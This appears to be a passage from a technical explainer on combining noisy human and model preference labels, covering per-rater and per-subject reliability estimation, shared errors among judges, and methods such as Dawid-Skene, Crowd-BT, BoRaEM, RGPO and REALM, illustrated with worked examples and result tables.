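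Language models that judge the same items can share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. Individual models were right 64% to 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72.0% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Even when Kohli supplied the correct answers, established ways of combining the votes, including Dawid-Skene, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and its expected accuracy under independence.

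Kohli summarizes the loss as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, n_eff is about 2.2. Adding similar judges could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three frontier models from different companies that were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues point out that this effective number describes how uncertain an average is and doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote. Models often learn from similar data, so the result also doesn't show how strongly human raters' errors are correlated.

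### Information from outside the labels

Labels alone can't reveal a shared misconception, so the developer needs another source of information. The most common is gold questions, which have known answers. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, describe how crowdsourcing platforms use them in an entrance quiz and hide them among ordinary questions. Platforms typically remove workers who do badly and discard all their labels.

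In tests by Zheng and colleagues, using a 20-question quiz to set workers' starting reliabilities changed Dawid-Skene's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Hidden gold questions generally helped more as their share grew, but the gains were uneven and were small on the tweet task, where 20 labels per item were already enough to identify the good workers.

Gold questions could help much more in the heart-drug example, where the consensus is wrong. On 20 representative questions, a generalist would get about 12 right and the cardiologist would get all 20. But the set has to include questions that mislead generalists. If a developer chose comparisons on which raters already agreed to save money, the questions would mostly test whether raters share the consensus.

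Gold answers can also have little effect when ordinary labels far outnumber them. When Zheng and colleagues mixed in gold questions, they updated each worker's reliability from the gold answers and the inferred answers together. If 20 of 1,000 heart-drug comparisons are gold, the generalists' estimated reliability stays close to 90%, because the inferred answers to the other 980 still follow the mistaken consensus. The developer would do better to calculate reliability from the gold questions alone and keep it fixed.

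Even with correct reliabilities, a weighted vote can still produce the wrong answer when raters make the same mistake. Suppose the developer sets the cardiologist's reliability at a cautious 95% and each generalist's at 58%. The cardiologist's vote then has a weight of 2.94 and each generalist's 0.32, so the cardiologist outvotes two generalists. But ten generalists who make the same mistake outvote the cardiologist with a combined weight of 3.23, because the formula counts their shared mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

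Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small trusted set to measure accuracy, find shared mistakes, and choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. One rule they tested gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. No fixed rule was best for every pattern of error, and their selection procedure chose plain majority voting on each of eight other datasets. Another option is to let reliability vary by subject, so that it can be estimated separately for the kinds of questions that mislead generalists.

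A trusted anchor rater can replace gold questions when nobody has settled the answers. The developer fixes the anchor's reliability in advance and estimates everyone else's from their agreement with the anchor. If the cardiologist is the anchor and really is always right, this method correctly estimates the generalists' reliability at 58%.

Treating an anchor as perfect is risky, though. Suppose the anchor and another doctor are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They agree 82% of the time, so the developer would underestimate the other doctor's reliability as 82%. If the developer knows that the anchor is right 90% of the time, the correction is simple:

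(0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90

The correction fails if both doctors learned the same outdated advice. When a question is about professional standards, choosing an anchor also means choosing whose standards count. Anchoring the mental health ratings to psychiatrist C would make A look unreliable because A has a different policy on disclaimers.

In the "surprisingly popular" vote, which Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017, each rater picks an answer and predicts how the others will vote. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than the raters predicted. The method needs no gold questions or anchor. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports that it provably recovers the truth even when experts are in the minority.

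Suppose ten people judge the metoprolol question. Seven choose answer A, the warm but wrong one, and predict that 90% of the group will do the same. The other three know about the drug and choose B, but they know the mistake is common, so they predict 75% for A. The average prediction for A is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75%, or 85.5%, but its actual share is 70%. B gets 30% of the votes, more than the 14.5% the group predicted, so B wins.

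The experts have to know that others make this mistake. If the three had assumed the danger was common knowledge and predicted only 20% for A, the average prediction for A would have been 69%. A's 70% would then have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have selected the wrong answer. Experts could easily make that error if they forget what it is like not to know something.

The method suits a choice between two answers better than a ranking like InstructGPT's, because predicting how others will rank a whole list requires too much information from each rater. Hosseini and colleagues found that even a few partial predictions produced better rankings than classical voting. But every prediction takes a rater's time, and the method still needs several raters per comparison, at least one of whom knows the answer.

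## Letting reliability differ by subject

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each judge equal numbers of medical and legal comparisons. Ann is right 90% of the time on medicine and 60% on law, Ben's rates are the reverse, and Carol is right 80% of the time on both. On one medical comparison, Ann picks answer X while Ben and Carol pick Y.

With one number per rater, Ann and Ben are each 75% reliable and Carol is 80% reliable, so their odds of being right are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. Ann chose X, and Ben and Carol chose Y, so the odds are 3 × 4 = 12 to 3 in favor of Y, which has a probability of 12/15, or 80%. With the reliabilities for medicine, the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for Ann, 1.5 to 1 for Ben and 4 to 1 for Carol. The odds are then 9 to 1.5 × 4 = 6 in favor of X, which has a probability of 9/15, or 60%.

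Accuracy over all medical questions changes less than you might expect from this case. With the averaged numbers, any two raters outvote the third, so the weighted vote is a plain majority vote and is right 87.6% of the time. With the medical numbers, Ann's answer always wins, and it is right 90% of the time. The larger problem is overconfidence on the 12% of medical questions where Ann disagrees with both of the others. The averaged numbers give Ben and Carol's answer an 80% probability on those questions, but it is right only 40% of the time.

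Those figures assume that the developer knows the true averages. If the Dawid-Skene model estimates one reliability per rater from the mixed labels, its estimates of those averages are wrong. Ann and Ben agree on 58% of all comparisons, and each agrees with Carol on 65%. The agreement formula from the previous section then gives reliabilities of 70% for Ann and Ben and 87.5% for Carol. Two raters who were each right 75% of the time on every subject would agree 62.5% of the time. Ann and Ben agree less often because each is strong where the other is weak, but the formula counts the lower agreement as lower reliability. With these estimates, Carol's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches hers. It is right 80% of the time, which is much less accurate than a plain majority vote, and collecting more labels would not improve it.

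### Deciding which questions are alike

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes each rater's answer with a probability distribution that can differ for every question and, since people get tired, at every moment. Nobody could estimate all of those distributions, because a rater usually judges a question only once. Usable models have to assume that a rater is about equally reliable on similar questions, and they differ mainly in how they define similarity.

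The simplest approach is to sort questions into subjects beforehand and give each rater a separate reliability in each one:

P(rater j is right on comparison i) = p_js, where s is the subject of comparison i

If a rater's reliability differs by subject, so does the log-odds weight of their vote. A developer can estimate these reliabilities by running the Dawid-Skene model on each subject separately. On medical questions alone, Ann agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Carol 74%, while Ben and Carol agree 56% of the time. From these rates, the agreement formula now gives the correct reliabilities of 90% for Ann, 60% for Ben and 80% for Carol.

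In 2010, Yan and colleagues replaced the table of reliabilities with a function of the item's features:

P(rater j is right on item i) = σ(w_j · x_i + γ_j)

Here x_i is a list of numbers that describe the item, w_j gives how much each of them raises or lowers this rater's reliability, and γ_j is the rater's starting level. If the only feature is 1 for medicine and 0 for law, Ann has γ = 0.41 and w = 1.79, which gives 60% on law and 90% on medicine. The formula can also use features that vary by degree, such as how technical a question is. Jin and colleagues describe extensions that add facts about the rater, so that raters with similar backgrounds get similar estimates. A developer could then make a first guess about a newly hired nurse's reliability from how other nurses have done.

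Also in 2010, Welinder and colleagues proposed a model that learns the features from the labels. Each item has a position x_i in a space with a few dimensions, and each rater has a direction w_j, a threshold τ_j and a noise level ν_j. With Φ for the cumulative probability of a bell curve,

P(rater j answers "yes" on item i) = Φ((w_j · x_i − τ_j) / ν_j)

Raters with different directions pay attention to different properties of an item, and a rater with a low threshold says yes too readily. The dimensions have no names, so a developer would have to inspect the items to see whether any dimension resembles medicine.

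The drawback of this flexibility is that the model needs several numbers for every item as well as for every rater. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Welinder's method was right 88.7% of the time on matching products, slightly less often than a majority vote. On tweets, where each item had many more labels, it reached 95.7%, almost level with the Dawid-Skene model. Both tasks were narrow, so the method had little chance to find differences between subjects.

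### Subjects from the text

A question's subject is easier to infer from its wording than from a handful of labels. Zheng and colleagues describe three systems from 2015 and 2016 that use the wording in different ways. FaitCrowd fits a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, while estimating the correct answers and each worker's skill on each topic. iCrowd also uses a topic model, but gives each worker a separate quality for every task. DOCS identifies the people, places and things that a task mentions and looks them up in a knowledge base to find the task's domains.

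Estimating topics and skills together lets the labels help with the sorting. In a simplified version, where each question has exactly one topic z,

P(z | words, labels) ∝ P(z) · P(words | z) · P(labels | z)

Suppose a short question could be about medicine or cooking. If the raters who usually agree on medical questions agree on this one, and the good cooks are split, the last term shifts the estimate toward medicine. But the same term can also let a topic drift away from its subject and become a collection of questions on which certain raters happen to agree.

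Zheng and colleagues did not test these three systems. They excluded methods that use task content because most of their datasets lacked the original tasks. Preference datasets don't have this problem, since every comparison includes the prompt and both answers. A developer today could also have a language model assign the subjects, which avoids interpreting unnamed topics.

### Clustering the raters

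Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, reduce the number of reliabilities by assuming that raters come in types too. In their d-type specialization model, every question has one of d types, every rater has one of d types, and the pair determines the reliability:

P(rater j is right on question i) = Q(t_i, w_j)

Here t_i is the question's type, w_j is the rater's type, and Q is a d-by-d table. All football fans are equally reliable on football questions. If the table were known, the best vote would use the usual log-odds weights. Since it isn't, the algorithm works in two stages.

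The first stage groups the raters. Every rater answers the same random set of questions, and the algorithm subtracts each pair's number of disagreements from its number of agreements. Two football fans often agree on football questions because both tend to be right. A football fan and a baseball fan agree less, because on each sport one of them is closer to guessing. An optimization step then finds groups whose members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The algorithm sends each remaining question to several raters from every group.

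The second stage determines which groups to trust. If the question types are known, the algorithm measures how lopsided each group's votes are on each type, averaged over many questions. Raters who know the answers mostly vote the same way, so a roughly even split suggests that a group is guessing. The algorithm drops groups that fall below a threshold and takes a majority vote of the rest. If the question types are unknown, it finds the group with the most lopsided vote on each question. Votes from that group get a weight of 1, and all other votes get a weight of 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.58 with four types.

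This procedure would also give wrong answers if a group shared a misconception, because that group would produce the most lopsided vote. The model's assumption that no group is worse than chance on any type excludes this case.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed workers photos of athletes from four sports and asked whether each athlete was over 30. Each of the 50 workers judged 400 of the 500 photos, 100 per sport. The table shows how often each group of workers was right, with the plain average of the four sports in the last row.

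| Questions about | Football group | Baseball group | Soccer group | Basketball group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 89% | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| Baseball | 61% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Soccer | 48% | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| Basketball | 53% | 45% | 52% | 95% |
| All four sports | 63% | 59% | 63% | 61% |

A method with one reliability per rater would estimate that all four groups are mediocre and almost equally reliable, so it would give them almost equal votes. If one worker from each group judged a football player, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right about 66% of the time, while the football group's worker alone would be right 89% of the time.

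The figures for matching groups are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the correct answers to assign workers to groups. Even someone who guessed every answer would score highest on some sport by chance. But with 100 answers per sport, a guesser's best score would average only about 55%, so chance can't explain scores around 90%.

In a second experiment, the groups judged whether films and series in four genres had come out after 2018. Each group was right 94% to 95% of the time on its own genre, but expertise overlapped more. For example, the romance and thriller groups were both right about 82% of the time on action titles, compared with 50% for the science-fiction group.

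In both experiments, the version that was given the question types made the fewest errors, by a margin that Kim and colleagues called large. The version that inferred the types also beat the Dawid-Skene methods and majority voting. The conditions were favorable, with four clearly separate types and about 40 labels per question. When the researchers kept only 40% of the athlete answers, or about 40 per worker and sport, the algorithm that was given the sports treated the baseball group as reliable on football in two thirds of the trials, although that group was right only 47% of the time. With 60% of the answers, it picked exactly the right group in every trial.

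### Clustering the questions

Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types*, divide the questions rather than the raters into two types. They prove that using one weight per rater can fail however many raters there are. In their clearest example, every rater is above chance on one type and equally far below it on the other, say 80% and 20% correct. Weights that favor the correct answers on one type then favor the wrong answers on the other.

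Separate weights solve this if the developer knows each rater's reliability on each type. But the developer could not tell from the labels alone that everyone is usually wrong on the second type, and the guarantee Mandal and colleagues prove for their estimator assumes that raters are better than chance on average on both types.

Their method codes answer A as +1 and answer B as −1. For each pair of questions, it multiplies each rater's two labels and averages the products over all raters. This average is far from zero when most raters understand both questions, because the products are consistent, and near zero when raters are guessing, because the products largely cancel. The method puts these averages into a table and computes the table's main eigenvector, a list with one number per question that captures the strongest pattern in the averages. Questions whose numbers are larger than average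 in absolute value go into one group, and the rest go into the other. The developer then runs an ordinary single-reliability method on each group.

This procedure separates easy questions from hard ones, but that does not always separate them by subject. In the opening example, it could not separate medical questions from legal ones, because Ann, Ben and Carol are, as a group, equally good at both.

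The table shows the percentage of wrong labels on the two datasets that Mandal and colleagues used unaltered. In Bluebird, 39 people each classified 108 photos of birds. In HC-TREC, 10 people each judged the relevance of 1,000 documents. The methods in the last three rows each estimate a single reliability per rater.

| Method | Bluebird, all together | Bluebird, split in two | HC-TREC, all together | HC-TREC, split in two |
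|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24.1 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Eigenvector ratio | 27.8 | 11.1 | 68.8 | 40.9 |
| Triangular estimation | 17.6 | 13.0 | 67.3 | 30.6 |
| Gradient descent | 25.9 | 13.0 | 30.8 | 40.8 |

On Bluebird, splitting the questions made all three methods clearly better than a majority vote. On HC-TREC, two of the methods did worse than guessing before the split, and most of their improvement only made up for that. Only triangular estimation beat the majority vote, by three percentage points, and gradient descent got worse. On other datasets, the researchers filled in missing labels with simulated ones that assumed an easy and a hard half, so those results are weaker evidence about real raters.

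Mandal and colleagues also ran the d-type algorithm on the same data. At its best setting, it got 24.8% of Bluebird and 38.2% of HC-TREC wrong, slightly worse than a majority vote on both. The method had worked well with four sports, but it did not help here, where the raters had no such clear specialties.

### What the extra numbers cost

MultiPref gives an idea of how much data a table of reliabilities needs. Four labels on each of its 10,461 comparisons make 41,844 labels, or about 184 for each of the 227 raters. Spread evenly over ten subjects, that is 18 labels for each rater in each subject. If a rater is right 75% of the time, the standard error of an estimate from 18 labels is

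√(0.75 × 0.25 / 18) ≈ 0.10

A rater whose true reliability is 75% could easily score 65% or 85%. A full table for MultiPref would have 2,270 entries, and about 100 of them would be off by more than 20 percentage points by chance alone.

| Model | Reliabilities to estimate | Labels for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per rater | 227 | 184 | 0.03 |
| One per rater and subject | 2,270 | 18 | 0.10 |
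| One per group of raters and subject, with ten groups | 100 | 418 | 0.02 |

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. With 18 medical labels each, Ann, Ben and Carol would be right about 16, 11 and 14 times. Suppose Ben and Carol each get one more right, making the counts 16, 12 and 15. The estimated odds of being right are then 8 to 1 for Ann, 2 to 1 for Ben and 5 to 1 for Carol. Ben's and Carol's odds multiply to 10, so the evidence favors their answer over Ann's by 10 to 8, and the benefit of separate reliabilities is lost.

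The standard errors in the table are also too small. They are calculated as if the developer knew which labels are right, but the model has to infer that from the same data. About 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, and leaving those out reduces the 18 labels to about 14. Labels are rarely spread evenly, either. Zheng and colleagues found that most crowdsourcing workers complete a few tasks and a small number complete a great many. And since *ResponseRank* defines MultiPref's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, an expert's labels should be concentrated in one or two subjects. That makes the estimate for the expert's own field more precise but leaves almost no labels for estimating their reliability in other subjects.

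The low figure for grouping raters in the table leaves out the labels needed to find the groups. In their simulations, Kim and colleagues had all 60 workers answer the same 200 questions out of 15,000. Doing the same with MultiPref's 227 raters would take 45,400 labels, more than the dataset contains. The guarantees for the spectral method assume that every rater labels every question, which would take almost 2.4 million labels for MultiPref.

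### Pulling noisy estimates toward the average

A developer doesn't have to choose between one reliability per rater and a full table. Shrinkage combines them by pulling each subject estimate toward the rater's overall score, and it pulls harder when there are fewer labels:

estimate = (k + m · p̄) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of correct labels in the subject, n is the total number of labels in it, p̄ is the rater's overall reliability, and m is the strength of the pull toward p̄, counted in labels. Suppose a rater is right on 14 of 18 medical comparisons, a raw score of 0.78, and 65% of the time overall. With m = 20, the estimate for medicine is (14 + 13) / 38 = 0.71. If the rater had been right on 140 of 180, the estimate would be 0.77, because overall reliability has little effect once there are enough medical labels.

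The right strength depends on how much raters vary between subjects. A strength of 20 means that a rater's reliability in a subject is typically about 10 percentage points from their overall score. If the typical distance were 5 points, the strength should be about 90, which would give an estimate of 0.67. If it were 20 points, the strength should be about 5, which would give 0.75.

The typical distance between a rater's reliability in one subject and their overall reliability is easier to estimate than any one rater's reliability, because all the raters provide evidence about it. Suppose the raw subject scores typically lie 15 points from the raters' overall scores, and chance alone would produce 11. Variances add, so the real variation is about √(15² − 11²), or 10 points. If the raw scores vary no more than chance would produce, the data give no reason to estimate reliability separately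 for each subject.

Shrinking toward the overall score can give badly wrong estimates for specialists. Suppose a cardiologist has judged almost only medical questions, is right 95% of the time overall, and got two of three legal comparisons right. With a strength of 20, the estimate for law is (2 + 19) / 23, or 91%, mostly because of the cardiologist's accuracy on medical questions.

It would be better to pull the estimate toward the score of comparable raters in the same subject. If people without legal training are right 60% of the time on law, the cardiologist's estimate becomes (2 + 12) / 23, or 61%. Jin and colleagues describe several similar models. One sorts workers into communities and smooths each worker's error rates toward those of the community, and a later version also estimates the number of communities. Others smooth toward the whole crowd. An expert rater's degree or job title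 could provide a starting point before there are any labels.

### What counts as a subject

Developers can define subjects by hand, with a topic model, or from the labels, and each method hides some differences. A developer might naturally choose "medicine" as a category, but that would treat a cardiologist and a dermatologist as equally qualified to judge the metoprolol question. A topic model might group a poem about a broken heart with a question about heart disease. Categories based on the labels reflect where raters agree. These categories are useful for voting but hard to explain to the people who hire raters.

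Narrower subjects capture differences in a rater's competence better but leave fewer labels for each estimate. Suppose a doctor has judged nine comparisons on cardiology and nine on dermatology. If the doctor's true reliabilities are 90% and 60%, a single medical score is off by about 18 percentage points on average (root mean square), while separate scores are off by about 14. If the true reliabilities are 80% and 70%, the single score is off by about 11 points and the separate scores are still off by about 14. With this little data, splitting medicine improves the estimates only when the gap is larger. Shrinkage makes this choice matter less, because a developer can pull the cardiology score toward the medical score and the medical score toward the overall one.

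Occasional sorting mistakes do limited damage. If a tenth of the questions filed under medicine were really about law, Ann's medical reliability would be estimated at 87% instead of 90%. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, their algorithm performed only slightly worse when 10% of the question types were wrong, and it still beat the methods that didn't use types.

Questions that belong to two subjects are harder. Suppose a user asks for a program that calculates drug doses, and the rater is the programmer from the first section, who is right on 95% of coding comparisons and 55% of medical ones. One option is to average the log-odds according to how much of the question belongs to each subject:

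log-odds of being right = 0.5 × 2.94 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.57

This corresponds to a reliability of 83%. A plain average of the two percentages gives 75%.

Neither number may be right, because reliability depends on what distinguishes the two answers. The programmer's 95% applies if one program crashes and the other works, but the 55% applies if both run and one uses the wrong dose. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a system that sorts comparisons by prompt alone would give them the same reliability. A developer could have a language model read both answers and name the main difference between them. Separate ratings for code quality and medical accuracy would avoid the problem, since each would need only one kind of reliability.

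### When the extra numbers pay

Raw subject scores are better than a rater's overall score only if the real differences between subjects are larger than the noise. With 18 labels per subject and a reliability around 65%, the noise is about 11 percentage points. The groups in the athlete experiment were about 30 points better on their own sport than on average, which is well above the noise. For Ann and Ben the difference is 15 points, which is only slightly above it. Carol is equally good at both subjects, so raw subject scores are no better for her. When the differences are small, well-chosen shrinkage reduces the error in the subject scores by moving them toward the overall score.

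Letting reliability differ by subject helps most when raters are close to guessing outside their own field. Suppose raters are divided equally among ten specialties and are right 90% of the time on their own subject. If they guess on everything else, a majority vote of randomly chosen raters needs about 420 labels per question to be right 95% of the time. Three specialists are enough, and 30 random raters would include about three. But if raters are right 60% of the time outside their field, the majority vote needs only about 37 labels. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that when raters guess outside their specialty, the number of labels a majority vote needs grows with the square of the number of subjects. They also show that knowing raters' specialties doesn't change how fast the number of labels needed grows if raters are better than chance on every subject.

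By this standard, hard science and medicine are good candidates, because untrained people seem to do little better than guess in those subjects. MultiPref as a whole is a weaker candidate, because its experts and crowd workers gave fairly similar labels.

Separate reliabilities don't by themselves solve the problem of shared error. All the comparisons in the heart-drug example belonged to one subject, and the Dawid-Skene model still estimated that the generalists were more reliable than the cardiologist. The developer needs gold questions or a trusted rater in every subject where generalists may share a mistake. Giving all 227 raters 20 gold questions in each of ten subjects would again take 45,400 labels.

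Starting with a few broad subjects is therefore more realistic than starting with a detailed table. With four subjects (medicine, law, code and everything else), MultiPref would have about 46 labels per rater in each subject, and the standard error would fall to 0.06. The developer could then save the gold questions for the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, and split a subject further only when the scores within it vary more than chance would explain.

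## Training on feedback weighted by reliability

A developer who has estimated each rater's reliability could combine the labels by weighted vote and then train the reward model as usual. But a vote needs several labels per comparison, and most preference data has only one. Several methods avoid this problem by learning the reward model's scores and the raters' reliability together. Once the model has learned from other people's labels what good answers look like, its predictions can be used in place of a second rater's labels. Comparing them with a particular rater's labels shows how often that rater disagrees, even on comparisons that nobody else judged.

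Suppose the reward model already scores the correct answer to the metoprolol question two points above the wrong one. In ordinary training, a generalist's vote for the wrong answer pushes the scores toward that answer with a slope of 0.88, while a cardiologist's vote for the correct answer pushes them the other way with a slope of 0.12. If the loss includes the generalist's sharpness of 0.25, the generalist's slope falls to 0.25 × σ(0.25 × 2), or 0.16. The cardiologist has a sharpness of 1, so that slope stays at 0.12. The wrong vote then pushes about 1.3 times as hard as the correct one, down from about seven times.

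### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013 to rank items from paid workers' comparisons. It adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = η_s · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_s) · σ(r_B − r_A)

With probability η_s, the rater reports the preference that the Bradley-Terry model would produce, and otherwise reports the opposite. An η of 0.5 means the rater is guessing. The rater in the earlier example, who judges carefully only a third of the time, has an η of 0.67.

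BoRaEM, which Shejole and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the sharpness formula σ(β_s(r_A − r_B)), with β between −1 and 1. The two formulas can describe equally accurate raters but treat their mistakes differently. The table shows how strongly a wrong label affects the model when it already favors the correct answer by 2 or 8 points. The two raters in the lower rows are about equally accurate at a gap of 2.

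| Formula in the loss | Push at a gap of 2 | Push at a gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Sharpness, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

Crowd-BT almost ignores a label that strongly contradicts the model, which is useful if the model is right and the rater clicked on the wrong button. But suppose the model has learned from generalists to favor a wrong answer by 8 points, and a cardiologist with an η of 0.95 picks the correct one. The slope for the cardiologist's label is then only 0.006, compared with almost 1 under the sharpness formula with a β of 1. Crowd-BT is therefore a poor choice if the developer wants a few experts to correct a mistake the model has already learned.

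### Sharpness and scores on one scale

BoRaEM's formula depends only on β multiplied by the score gap. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine either on its own. To fix the scale, Shejole and colleagues shift the scores to average zero after each round of estimation, rescale them so that their typical size (root mean square) is 1, and adjust the β values to compensate. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so here too a developer has to assume that raters are mostly right.

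Within each round, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It holds the scores fixed and raises β for raters whose picks agree with them, then holds β fixed and recalculates the scores. A mild prior pulls each β toward zero. The estimate settles at 0.42 for a rater who is right on three of four pairs with a score gap of 2, and at 0.55 for one who is right on 300 of 400 such pairs. BoRaEM therefore treats a rater with few labels as closer to guessing, whereas the shrinkage in the previous section pulled estimates toward an average.

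Letting β vary by subject, which Shejole and colleagues did not do, would leave the scale of the scores undetermined within each subject. A developer could double the scores of all medical answers and halve every rater's medical β without changing any predicted choice. The developer could still tell from the labels that one rater's medical β is four times another's, but not whether raters as a group judge medicine badly or the medical answers are close in quality. Rescaling all scores together would not settle this, so the developer would have to choose a scale for each subject, perhaps by assuming that good and bad answers differ by as much in medicine as in code. A reward model that shares features across subjects would limit the problem but not necessarily remove it.

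### Face ages and reading difficulty

Shejole and colleagues tested these methods on two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photos was older, and in the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the correct order, according to the people's real ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

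| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Modeling the raters improved results by 0.2 points on faces and up to 2 points on reading. There was little room for improvement on faces because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age differences. Each photo also appeared in about 55 comparisons, so many individual mistakes canceled out.

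The gap widened when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of spammers rose to 44% of the workers, plain Bradley-Terry got much worse, while BoRaEM and a close relative held up best, followed by Crowd-BT.

Another simulation more closely resembles the situation of a developer who has already screened out spammers. The simulated workers ranged from guessing to fully competent, and none was systematically wrong. When comparisons were scarce, plain Bradley-Terry beat the methods that estimated competence, because those methods had to estimate more parameters from the same data. Dividing each rater's labels among ten subjects would make this problem worse.

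None of these tests let reliability vary by subject, and each covered one narrow task with a fixed list of items to rank. A chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, so a developer would need a reward model to generalize from one answer to another.

### RGPO on real preference data

Huang and colleagues applied reliability estimates to language models in July 2026 with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Unlike BoRaEM, it finishes estimating reliability before training starts:

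1. It converts each label to "A is better," "B is better" or "tie" and runs the Dawid-Skene model, which gives a confusion matrix for each rater and a most probable label for each comparison.
2. It drops the comparisons whose most probable label is a tie.
3. It averages the three probabilities of a correct label in each rater's matrix to get one reliability per rater.
4. For each remaining comparison, it looks at the raters who chose a side and calculates P, the share of their combined reliability that belongs to the raters who chose A.
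5. It turns P into a weight and multiplies the comparison's DPO loss by it.

The weight depends on how far the raters agree:

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ · (1 + tanh(s / λ))

With the default λ of 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the weight is 0.51. A unanimous comparison therefore counts only 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split, so the correction is fairly gentle.

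Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. They then measured win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with model judges picking the winners. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores. With DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for answer length, by 1.1 to 3.0 points.

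RGPO's gains were largest with SimPO, but some of them only reduced the harm SimPO had done. Llama's raw AlpacaEval win rate was 31.6% before any training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut it to 12.3%, and adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the starting point.

An ablation on Llama, trained with DPO on MultiPref, removed one part of the method at a time to show where the gains came from.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
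|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Weights only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Estimated labels only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.60 |

The weights alone gave no clear improvement over plain DPO. The estimated labels alone gave most of the improvement from using both, and adding the weights to them gave about one more point.

The estimated labels also contained many more ties. When Huang and colleagues gave MultiPref's raters equal votes, 12% of comparisons were ties, compared with 29% under RGPO. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Both methods drop ties before training, so RGPO trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues list shorter training time as a further benefit, but training time fell by about 19%, the same as the reduction in training pairs.

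Much of the gain may therefore come from discarding doubtful comparisons, which doesn't necessarily require knowing which raters are reliable. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removed labels whose raters had said they were unsure or guessing. It helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels. A fairer test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing them by rater disagreement alone.

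HelpSteer2 provides another reason for doubt. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed labels as the work of one rater, all the second-listed labels as the work of another, and so on. They found that scoring patterns differed between positions, which may reflect real differences between people. Still, RGPO improved most of the scores even though the reliability estimates were for list positions rather than individual people.

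The results also don't show whether the trained models became more accurate in difficult subjects, because the model judges gave only an overall preference. RGPO used a single reliability estimate for each rater across all subjects. Even so, some raters had too few labels for a good estimate. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest estimates, those under 0.4, mainly to raters who had judged very few comparisons.

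### REALM and a score for each rater and task

REALM is the only one of these methods whose published tests gave each rater a separate reliability for each task. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, first released in April, fine-tuned language models to choose from a fixed list of answers. They modeled each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a guess:

P(rater i gives label y) = e_i · P_model(y) + (1 − e_i) / K

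Here K is the number of options and e_i is rater i's expertise, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always follows the model's probabilities. Training adjusts the model and every e_i together. With two options, the formula is the same as Crowd-BT's if η = (1 + e) / 2.

Ghiasvand and colleagues first tested a single reliability score per rater on real crowd labels for personal attacks, toxic comments, movie reviews and emotions. The table shows the 250-million-parameter model's accuracy when trained on one crowd label per item and when trained on correct labels.

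| Task | Ordinary training | REALM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Movie reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
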